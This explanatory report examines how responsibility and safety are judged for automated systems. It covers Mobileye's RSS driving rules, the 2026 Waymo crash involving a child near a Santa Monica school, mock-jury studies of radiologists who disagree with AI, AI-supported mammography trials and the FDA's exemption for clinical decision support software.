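The fifth rule changes this verdict. After its one-second response, the rear car is travelling at 22 metres per second and has 55.5 metres to stop, so it needs to brake at only 4.36 metres per second squared. If it brakes at 4.4 instead of 4, it stops with half a metre to spare. It could even brake at 4 for three seconds, then at 8, and still stop with more than a metre to spare. The fifth rule allows braking of up to B, because the driver behind should already have left enough room for that. A rear car that could have braked harder and didn't has broken the fifth rule, so it shares responsibility for the crash.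 It avoids responsibility only if it couldn't brake any harder, which might be true of a heavily loaded lorry.

The distance rule assumes comfortable braking, which leaves the rear car with braking capacity in reserve. The fifth rule requires the car to use that reserve to avoid a crash, which is a strength of the full model. With these values, the rear car could avoid a collision by braking at 6.8, even if the front car stopped dead. Anyone who tests a car against the distance formula alone would miss this duty and could clear a car that had caused an easily avoidable crash.

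### From "blame" to "duty of care"

Mobileye's wording became gentler over time. Early versions of the paper set out to formalise "accident blame" and called the moment that determines fault the "Blame Time". Later versions presented RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in negligence law. They renamed the Blame Time the "Danger Threshold time" and described a road user as "responsible" for failing to make the proper response. Mobileye lists a 2018 talk by Shalev-Shwartz on formalising the duty of care for self-driving cars.

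The definitions changed as well as the vocabulary, and in some crashes the fault moved.

| Crash | Who is at fault in the early version | Who is at fault in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| The front car brakes harder than the model assumes | The rear car | The front car, and also the rear car if it could have avoided the crash |
| A car cuts in too close, but the car behind could still have avoided it | The car that cut in | Both |
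| A hidden child steps out from behind a parked car | The car, unless the child moved impossibly fast or another narrow exception applies | Probably not the car, if it responded properly once the child appeared |
| The car ahead swerves round a stopped car at the last moment, and the next car hits it | The car that hit it | Possibly nobody in the crash |

The early version assigned fault based on positions and speeds at the Blame Time, so a driver who had been cut off was cleared however badly they reacted afterwards. The later version also holds drivers responsible for how they respond once the danger has begun. This is closer to a duty of care, and it is better for safety because it gives everyone in a developing crash a duty to act.

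The later version also drops the claim that somebody in every crash is to blame. In the last row of the table, the following car is allowed to assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. The car ahead failed to do so, but it drove away and was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is then unclear. A court might also struggle to assign responsibility if a victim in the stopped car sued.

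The third row matters most because it shows where the later version requires less of the car. Under the early version, the car was responsible for hitting a pedestrian, with only narrow exceptions, such as when the car had already stopped. Under the later version, the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into its path. The later version also gives pedestrians priority on typical residential streets and requires cars to be cautious there, so whether the car is at fault could depend on how someone has classified the road.

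### A blameless car can still be dangerous

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects to using blame as a measure of safety at all. In *The AV Blame Game* (2022), he imagines an automated car that crashes twice as often as human drivers, though every crash could be proven in court to be someone else's fault.

Mobileye's rules allow a car to brake sharply and often for no reason, as long as it stays within their limit on how hard a car may brake. Human drivers who follow too closely will run into it, and under the rules the human will be at fault for each of those crashes. The paper proves that there would be no collisions if every road user obeyed the rules, a state it calls utopia. The proof does not show how many collisions there will be on a road shared with people who tailgate.

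The paper's example of a pedestrian at a red light raises a similar doubt. A car with a green light approaches someone standing on the pavement in front of the crossing. The car may keep its normal speed and assume that the person will wait. Most drivers do the same, since traffic could hardly move otherwise. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. But a careful driver might slow down for a child or someone looking at a phone, and the rule gives the car no reason to do so.

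Some of Koopman's criticism doesn't apply to RSS. He thinks that after any crash the designers should ask whether the car could have avoided it, even by doing something that traffic law doesn't require. The fifth rule applies nearly the same test. His example is an automated car that stays in its lane and hits someone driving the wrong way, when it could have pulled over. RSS would require that car to brake to a stop, and also to swerve if swerving would safely avoid the collision.

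The objection to treating obedience to the rules as proof of safety still holds. Only counting crashes and miles can show how often cars that obey the rules crash among real drivers, so the proof can add to mileage evidence but cannot replace it. The fifth rule also applies only once the situation is already dangerous, and much of good driving is slowing down before that.

### Reacting fast and slowing early: the child in Santa Monica

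At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo uses its own driving software, not Mobileye's, but the crash is a good test of what a driving rule should require. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts.

The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, but had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet earlier. It braked and struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

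Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) defends the car's performance. The software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the car hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's faster reaction cut the impact energy by more than four fifths, because energy rises with the square of speed. This is a substantial benefit, and many human drivers outside a school are not fully attentive.

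Koopman replies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo chose the wrong comparison. Waymo's model measures how a sober driver who is always watching the hazard reacts once the child is visible. It leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down because it was drop-off time at a school. Koopman would compare the robotaxi with a careful and competent human who sees a line of stopped cars, expects children among them, and adjusts their driving.

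The robotaxi would probably have stopped before it reached her if it had kept to the 15 mph limit for another 40 feet and then braked just as quickly and as hard. According to Waymo, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6. Under steady braking, the distance needed is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes 289 − 36 = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes only 225.

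The same arithmetic applies to the slower-reacting human in Waymo's model. That driver slows from 17 mph to 14, which uses 93 units, while stopping from 9 mph uses 81, so the same driver passing the queue at 9 mph would also have stopped, without reacting any faster. These estimates are rough because the published speeds are rounded and real brakes take time to build up force. They also assume that the girl would have appeared at the same distance in front of the car. But she had almost cleared the car's path when its right side hit her, so arriving even a fraction of a second later might have been enough to avoid hitting her.

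None of this proves that 17 mph was careless. The car was traveling 8 mph below the limit, so it wasn't keeping to the posted speed regardless of its surroundings. The preliminary facts are consistent with Waymo's software having slowed the car for the school, but also with the car accelerating out of the turn.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order recalls, opened an investigation five days after the crash. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) describes a scene with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and examines how the software is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had passed through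 a school zone and how the software recognises groups of children. It also requested video of the 30 seconds before the impact. The answers appear to be redacted in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome. The NTSB's own no-blame investigation was still open in September 2026 and had not named a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate recall query in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations.

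Mobileye's published material supports two different answers to NHTSA's question. On its website, Mobileye illustrates the fourth rule with a crowded school drop-off zone, where people drive extra carefully because children are unpredictable, and says automated cars must show similar caution. But the later version of the paper lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step out. Under that assumption, the robotaxi would have had no duty to slow down until the girl appeared, and it braked hard as soon as she did.

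Without this assumption, a car would have to allow for a child behind every parked car and could never go faster than a crawl. Even at 10 mph, with a half-second response and braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 3.5 metres to stop. Human drivers judge how likely a child is to appear, so they slow down more outside a school at 8.30 in the morning than at midnight. RSS uses assumptions about what can and cannot happen, not how likely it is. However, it does let the assumed speeds of hidden road users vary with the place and the conditions. A regulator could use that to require cars near schools to allow for a child stepping out at a walking or running pace. Cars would then be at fault if they didn't slow down early.

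### What the model is good for, and who uses it

RSS is unusually easy to check. An investigator who knows the positions and speeds of two cars can calculate when, if ever, the gap between them became unsafe, and then check whether each car responded properly. These checks need better records than the law currently requires, since even the recorder that UN rules require for Level 3 cars does not store what the car detected.

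Users of the model must also state their assumptions. Human drivers have some idea of how hard the car ahead might brake, but nobody can inspect it. RSS states this assumption as a number that regulators can dispute and change. They can also trace the 5-metre shortfall in the example to the assumed braking of 8 m/s², and calculate that assuming 10 m/s² would have kept the car 5 metres further back.

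Hasuo describes several uses for the rules. Engineers can score a journey by how much room the car left beyond the required minimum. They can also use the rules as a safety layer around a sophisticated controller, which drives most of the time while a monitor checks the safety conditions. When a condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and makes the proper response, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the sophisticated one. This layer protects the car only in the kinds of scene for which someone has written and proved a rule, and Hasuo warns that there are a huge number of kinds to cover. Perception errors can also undermine the rules.

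People proposed early on that RSS could settle liability. Hasuo argues that the unclear limits of a maker's responsibility burden the industry, and that RSS would clarify them because a car that followed its five rules would not be responsible for a crash. This would suit carmakers, but no court has to accept it. A judge deciding a negligence claim might conclude that reasonable care required slowing down near a school even if the formula allowed a higher speed. A written assumption that hidden children will stay put could then count against the maker, as an entry in a hazard log can.

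Standards bodies have adopted parts of the approach. Mobileye points to a 2019 Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define minimum distances, dangerous situations and proper responses. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, a standard that an international engineering association published in 2022. It covers the assumptions automated cars make about other road users, and specifies which kinds developers should consider but lets them choose the numbers.

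In 2026 Mobileye still presents the five rules as its account of how an automated car should drive. Outsiders can't easily tell how the rules affected the way cars drove in 2025 and 2026. The safe-distance formula is public, but they generally don't know which response time and braking values a particular car uses, and plausible values can give a safe distance at 45 mph of anywhere from about 34 metres to more than 60. A regulator that wanted to rely on RSS would need makers to disclose those values and report how often their cars crash while obeying the rules.

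## Radiologists reading scans with AI: the workflow juries forgive and the workflow that finds disease

Under Mobileye's rules, a car that followed the right procedure is not responsible for a crash it could not avoid. Mock jurors seem to judge radiologists in a similar way. In two American experiments, the radiologist always missed the same brain bleed, but the share of jurors who found fault ranged from 34 to 75 per cent. The share depended on an AI system's result for the scan, what the jurors knew about the system's error rate, and whether the radiologist had looked at the scan before seeing the AI's result. Breast screening trials instead measure how much disease radiologists find when they work with AI.

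### How mock jurors judged the same mistake

The first experiment, by Brown University psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Xi and Shroff (2025) describe its design in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In the experiment, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each participant answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

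The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
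| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI also missed the bleed, it gave the radiologist little protection, since the gap between 50 and 56.3 per cent could easily be chance. The share of jurors who sided with the patient rose by almost 17 points when the AI found the bleed. Jurors had some reason for this, because that radiologist had received a warning, but hindsight probably also played a part. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a specialist who didn't. An AI mark on the image also points out the abnormality, and some hospitals keep those marks permanently, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

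Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they learn that it makes mistakes. The 50 per cent figure is an odd excuse, because if half of the AI's alarms are false, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a good reason to look again. It probably worked because jurors had assumed the AI was nearly always right. The effect was much weaker for lung cancer, where the error rates moved opinion by only six or seven points. With about 136 people in each group, differences that small could be chance.

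The second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, changed the radiologist's routine instead of the AI's. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to rule out bleeding before they give t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make a bleed worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug and suffers permanent brain damage.

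In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of the 142 people who read that version, 106 (75 per cent) found a breach of the duty of care. In the other version, the radiologist read the scan without the AI, then again with its result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 140 people who read that version, 74 (53 per cent) found a breach. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), that is close to the figure for a radiologist who used no AI, so the extra reading removed the added blame for disagreeing with a correct AI.

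AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers suggest a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. This explanation does not fit the case well, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Jurors may instead have given credit for effort. The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, so a strict juror could have judged that version more harshly.

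Both experiments used short written cases, so participants had far less information than a real jury would. The second also does not show whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the disease too. Still, a 22-point difference for the same error is large enough to matter to a hospital's lawyers.

### What a trial of 106,000 women found

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that compared this practice with a workflow built around AI. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

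In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of scans went to a single reader. That is about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45 per cent cut that matches the measured fall in workload.

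| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that were diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Their rate is a good check on whether a screening method misses dangerous tumours. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, as it was designed to do, but did not establish that the rate fell.

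The table shows that screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have caught, and others might never have caused harm, so detecting them would be overdiagnosis. The gain in detection held for invasive cancers, which is reassuring, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

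A German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7 without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000.

### Is the workflow that looks careful the one that finds more?

The existing evidence on blame and on detection comes from different workflows, and no study found so far has measured both for the same one. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that researchers still need to compare workflows for accuracy.

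| Workflow | Blame | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist reads once, after the AI | 75% of mock jurors found a breach | Not compared with reading twice |
| One radiologist reads before and after the AI | 53% found a breach | Not compared with reading once |
| AI sorts scans to one or two radiologists | Not tested | 80.5% of cancers found, against 73.8% with two radiologists |
| AI and radiologist read separately | Not tested | At least as many cancers found as with two radiologists |

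The Swedish workflow replaces two radiologists with one for most women, but it finds more cancer and would not necessarily look worse in court. Two radiologists still read the scans with the highest scores, so the situation that mock jurors punished most, a lone radiologist dismissing an alarm after one look, would be unusual in Sweden. If a lone radiologist there missed a cancer, the software would usually have given the scan a lower score too. That resembles the version in which the AI also missed the disease, where jurors were no harsher than they were without AI. A patient's lawyer could still argue that a second radiologist would have read the scan under the old system, and neither experiment tested how jurors would respond.

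Reading each scan before and after seeing the AI's result might well improve accuracy. Bernstein and colleagues presume that it does, since a radiologist who has already formed an opinion should be harder to sway. But it also takes time. If every radiologist in the Swedish AI group had read each scan twice, the number of readings would have risen from 1.1 to 2.2 per scan, slightly more than with two radiologists and no AI. A second reading is probably quicker than a first, but the routine that jurors prefer could still use up much of the time that AI saves, which radiologists could otherwise spend on other patients.

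Another design gets an independent opinion without asking any radiologist to read a scan twice. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even if no reader had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 9 per cent more. This workflow would be a good candidate for the next mock-jury study because it has trial evidence of detection and a feature that may have impressed jurors, which is that radiologists form their judgment before seeing the AI's.

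### Why a human check adds less than it seems

Suppose an AI misses 10 per cent of cases of a disease and a radiologist working alone misses 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, the radiologist will miss 20 per cent of the cases that the AI misses, so only 2 per cent of all cases will be missed by both. A company that tested the AI and the radiologist separately could put that figure in a safety case.

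Human readers and AI are unlikely to make independent errors, however, because a tumour that is hard for a person to see is often hard for software too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI detected 54 per cent of all the cancers that appeared over 39 months, but only 25 per cent of the interval cancers, which the human readers had missed. If the errors were independent, the two figures should have been about equal. Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible on the scan, which would explain part of the gap. The AI still found some cancers that people had missed, but fewer than independence would predict.

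Seeing the AI's answer can make the overlap worse. Let a be the share of cases the AI misses and m the share of those that the radiologist also misses. The radiologist usually has the final say as well, and may dismiss a share d of the AI's correct alarms. The share of cases that the pair misses is then

am + (1 − a)d

The table uses invented values for m and d, and keeps a at 10 per cent.

| How the radiologist behaves | m | d | Cases missed |
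|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently, accepts every correct alarm | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Ignores the AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Relies on the AI, accepts every correct alarm | 60% | 0% | 6% |
| Relies on the AI, dismisses a few correct alarms | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 10% |

In the fourth row, the human check makes detection slightly worse than the AI alone. The radiologist trusts the AI too much when it flags nothing and slightly too little when it flags something. The check could still be worthwhile if it spared many healthy people further tests, but it would not be the safeguard against missed disease that one would expect from the 2 per cent figure.

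### How far clinicians follow a wrong machine

Automation bias raises m. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, so m rose from 29 to 61 per cent. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at fewer places per second on those scans.

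Wrong advice from an AI can do as much harm as no advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

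Neither experiment shows how often this happens in a clinic. Both included far more AI errors than occur in ordinary practice, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Taib and colleagues tested only one company's software, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers in that study had little experience of working with AI. The bias may also have little to do with AI itself. Sánchez cites a study in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

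Automation bias can coexist with the good results from Sweden. A radiologist may overlook more of the cancers that the AI misses and still find more in total, because the AI flags others the radiologist would have overlooked. A randomised trial of the whole workflow captures both effects, so it is better evidence of safety than separate tests of the software and its users.

Training may not remove the problem. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them deliberately wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Doctors who use AI may also become less skilled at working without it. At four Polish centres, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per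 cent afterwards. That comparison was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

Doctors also dismiss good advice, which raises d. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent, those without scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. GPT-4 is now old, and the trial did not establish why the doctors who used it gained so little. But doctors with the final say evidently don't always benefit from a more accurate machine.

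### The clinician as a liability sink

If the human check is unreliable, the person performing it may take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares such a person to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The idea closely resembles the moral crumple zone but specifically concerns legal liability. The lead author, Tom Lawton, runs clinical AI for a hospital trust in Bradford and declares an interest as "a potential liability sink".

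Hospital AI software turns a patient's electronic data into a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or replaces with another decision. NHS guidance in England requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Yet the clinician may not know, for example, that a diabetes system is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

English law makes the clinician the easiest party to sue. A patient who sues the software company for a defective product has to find and prove the defect, which requires expensive experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A doctor's negligence is easier to prove, and the hospital, as the employer, has to pay the damages. The hospital or clinician could try to recover some of the money from the software company, but would have the same trouble proving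 the defect, and the company's contract may exclude such claims.

Companies have another reason to keep a clinician in this position. According to Lawton and colleagues, a product that supports a decision reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one that makes a diagnosis. In the C + sH model, human sign-off therefore lowers both C and s for the maker, as driver supervision does for carmakers.

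*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) takes the criticism further, arguing that the arrangement fails patients too. Its example is a doctor who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to needless and harmful treatment. To override it, the doctor must write a justification, reassure the patient and risk a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right. US, European and World Health Organization guidance recommends that clinicians review AI outputs. The article objects that this assumes busy clinicians can reliably catch a complex system's errors while also caring for patients.

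Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, had already described the dilemma: the AI adds little if clinicians work out their own answer every time, but they are not a safeguard if they accept its answer blindly. This is persuasive for advice such as a drug dose, where checking the answer takes nearly as much work as producing it. It is less so for mammograms, because looking closely at a spot the software has marked is much quicker than searching the whole image. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

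The mock-jury results partly support the liability sink idea. An AI that found the disease hurt the radiologist's case, while one that missed it did not significantly help. But jurors judged only the radiologist and could not assign any fault to the software company, so the experiments cannot show how a jury would divide fault between them.

The liability sink is still a well-argued prediction about what the law will do, because there are few real cases to learn from. Sánchez relays a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

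Lawton and colleagues propose that software should show the likely result of each option instead of recommending a decision, so that the clinician and patient can decide together. They think clinicians would be more willing to accept liability for a decision they understood. Most radiology software already works somewhat like this, by highlighting areas without writing the report. The mock jurors still penalised a radiologist who disagreed with the software, so the redesign may make liability fairer without reducing it.

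### Clinicians do overrule AI, and fear of a lawsuit may stop them

The strongest evidence for human checks comes from false alarms. In a Swedish trial, about 100 of every 1,000 women in the AI group had a mammogram with the top score. An interim analysis found that radiologists recalled only 22 of every 1,000 for more tests. Even if every recalled woman had a top score, the radiologists cleared at least 78 of the 100. A top score is a reason for a second reading, not a diagnosis, so the radiologists weren't correcting an error every time they cleared a woman. But if they had simply deferred to the software, they would have recalled several times as many healthy women.

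Taib and colleagues also tested 14 mammograms on which the AI raised a false alarm. Their readers correctly cleared a median of 21 per cent of these when working alone and 39 per cent with the AI, so the false alarms did not cause more errors. It is less certain whether the readers were correcting the AI. In one example shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the false prompts had suspicion scores of only 10 and 35 out of 100, and readers may have found these low scores reassuring.

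Radiologists can also grow more confident about disagreeing with AI. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports on interviews at an NHS service that introduced AI for chest X-rays. Some radiologists were wary of contradicting it at first but soon became comfortable doing so, and came to think liability would be no more of a problem than before. The interviews don't show whether they were right to overrule the software.

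Human checks therefore seem to work better against false alarms than against missed disease, which makes sense because an alarm gives the radiologist something specific to examine and a miss does not. A safety case should credit the human reader separately for catching each kind of error.

Liability may weaken the kind of checking that people do well. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the mock-jury studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who thinks an alarm is false can avoid that risk by ordering another test. This is defensive medicine, care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The extra test causes the patient anxiety and discomfort and adds to costs that everyone shares.

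Suppose a follow-up test does patients more good than harm only when their chance of disease is above 2 per cent. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might order it whenever the chance is above 1 per cent. The extra patients tested would have a 1 to 2 per cent chance of disease, so the test would find one case for every 50 to 100 of them. This defensive testing would greatly benefit a few of these patients but leave the group as a whole worse off.

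There is little evidence that doctors respond to AI in this way. In a survey of American breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, but this does not show that they order extra tests. Sánchez calls the claim that AI increases defensive testing plausible but untested. The two Swedish groups had equal rates of false positives, which is also evidence against a large effect there, though Swedish radiologists do not face American juries.

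Doctors may face pressure to agree with AI even where there are no juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults, and German doctors, to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so the German doctors' views matter. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, they rated the reasonableness of accepting its advice at 6.03 out of 7 and of rejecting it at 5.31. American adults gave 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, every group rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Rejecting the standard dose also meant departing from normal care, so the AI was only part of the reason for the lower ratings.

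English law may give more protection to a doctor who disagrees with an AI. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for failing to defer to a machine with a better average record. The test is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision and whether that opinion is logically defensible. In Berz's view, doctors have a duty to rely on an AI only if the hospital has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its advice.

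Some accountability also helps safety. Dratsch argues in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. But the penalty in the mock-jury studies applies to only one kind of mistake. Radiologists face more blame for wrongly dismissing an alarm, but wrongly accepting one rarely leads to a lawsuit as serious as a missed bleed would.

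Measuring the AI's error rates in each hospital could reduce this imbalance and improve safety. Engineers need those figures to know whether the software still works after an update or a change of scanner. Lawyers could use them to show that dismissing an alarm was reasonable. In Sweden, no cancer was found during the trial in more than 90 of every 100 women with a top score, a far higher rate of false alarms than the 50 per cent that made mock jurors more lenient. If a hospital recorded only its radiologists' disagreements with the AI, those records could be used against them, and they would lack the error rates that help explain their decisions.

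## The US exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that reads mammograms or brain scans as a medical device. Much other hospital software, known as clinical decision support, uses a patient's record rather than images to suggest a diagnosis, a drug or a test. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software from device regulation, on condition that a clinician can review the reasons for its advice. The exemption relies on the clinician's review to keep patients safe, but that review also makes the clinician easy to blame when the advice is wrong.

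### The four criteria

The exemption is part of the 21st Century Cures Act. Software must meet all four of its criteria, which the FDA (2026) interprets in non-binding guidance:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a recorded diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
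3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria limit the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device. The third criterion limits the software's output, which may inform a doctor's judgment but not replace or direct it. Software that advises patients does not qualify for the exemption.

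For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. Developers should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any missing or unexpected data.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up tests after a mammogram. Its purpose is clear, the decision is not urgent, and the developer summarizes its performance. The software still counts as a device and does not qualify for the exemption, because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer kept training and test data separate, or which variables mattered most for this patient.

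These disclosures are demanding, but a developer does not have to show that clinicians read the explanation or that reading it helps them catch errors. The FDA does say that some developers may need to run usability tests. It sets no minimum accuracy for exempt software, so a developer could meet the fourth criterion by honestly describing a study in which its software performed badly.

### What changed in January 2026

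The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a further version on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment first. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) suggests this could expose the changes to a legal challenge. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) compares the old and new versions.

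| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | A device; exempt software had to offer options | Still fails the third criterion, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | A device | The FDA won't enforce device rules for some, such as long-term heart risk |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth, and in most of the FDA's examples the third as well |
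| Explanation of the method | Detailed | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

The change on single recommendations is sensible, because if only one antibiotic suits a patient, a rule that makes the software list three adds two bad suggestions. But Covington, a law firm, notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to guess when one answer is enough. The FDA has also only promised not to enforce the rules against such software, and it can reverse that decision.

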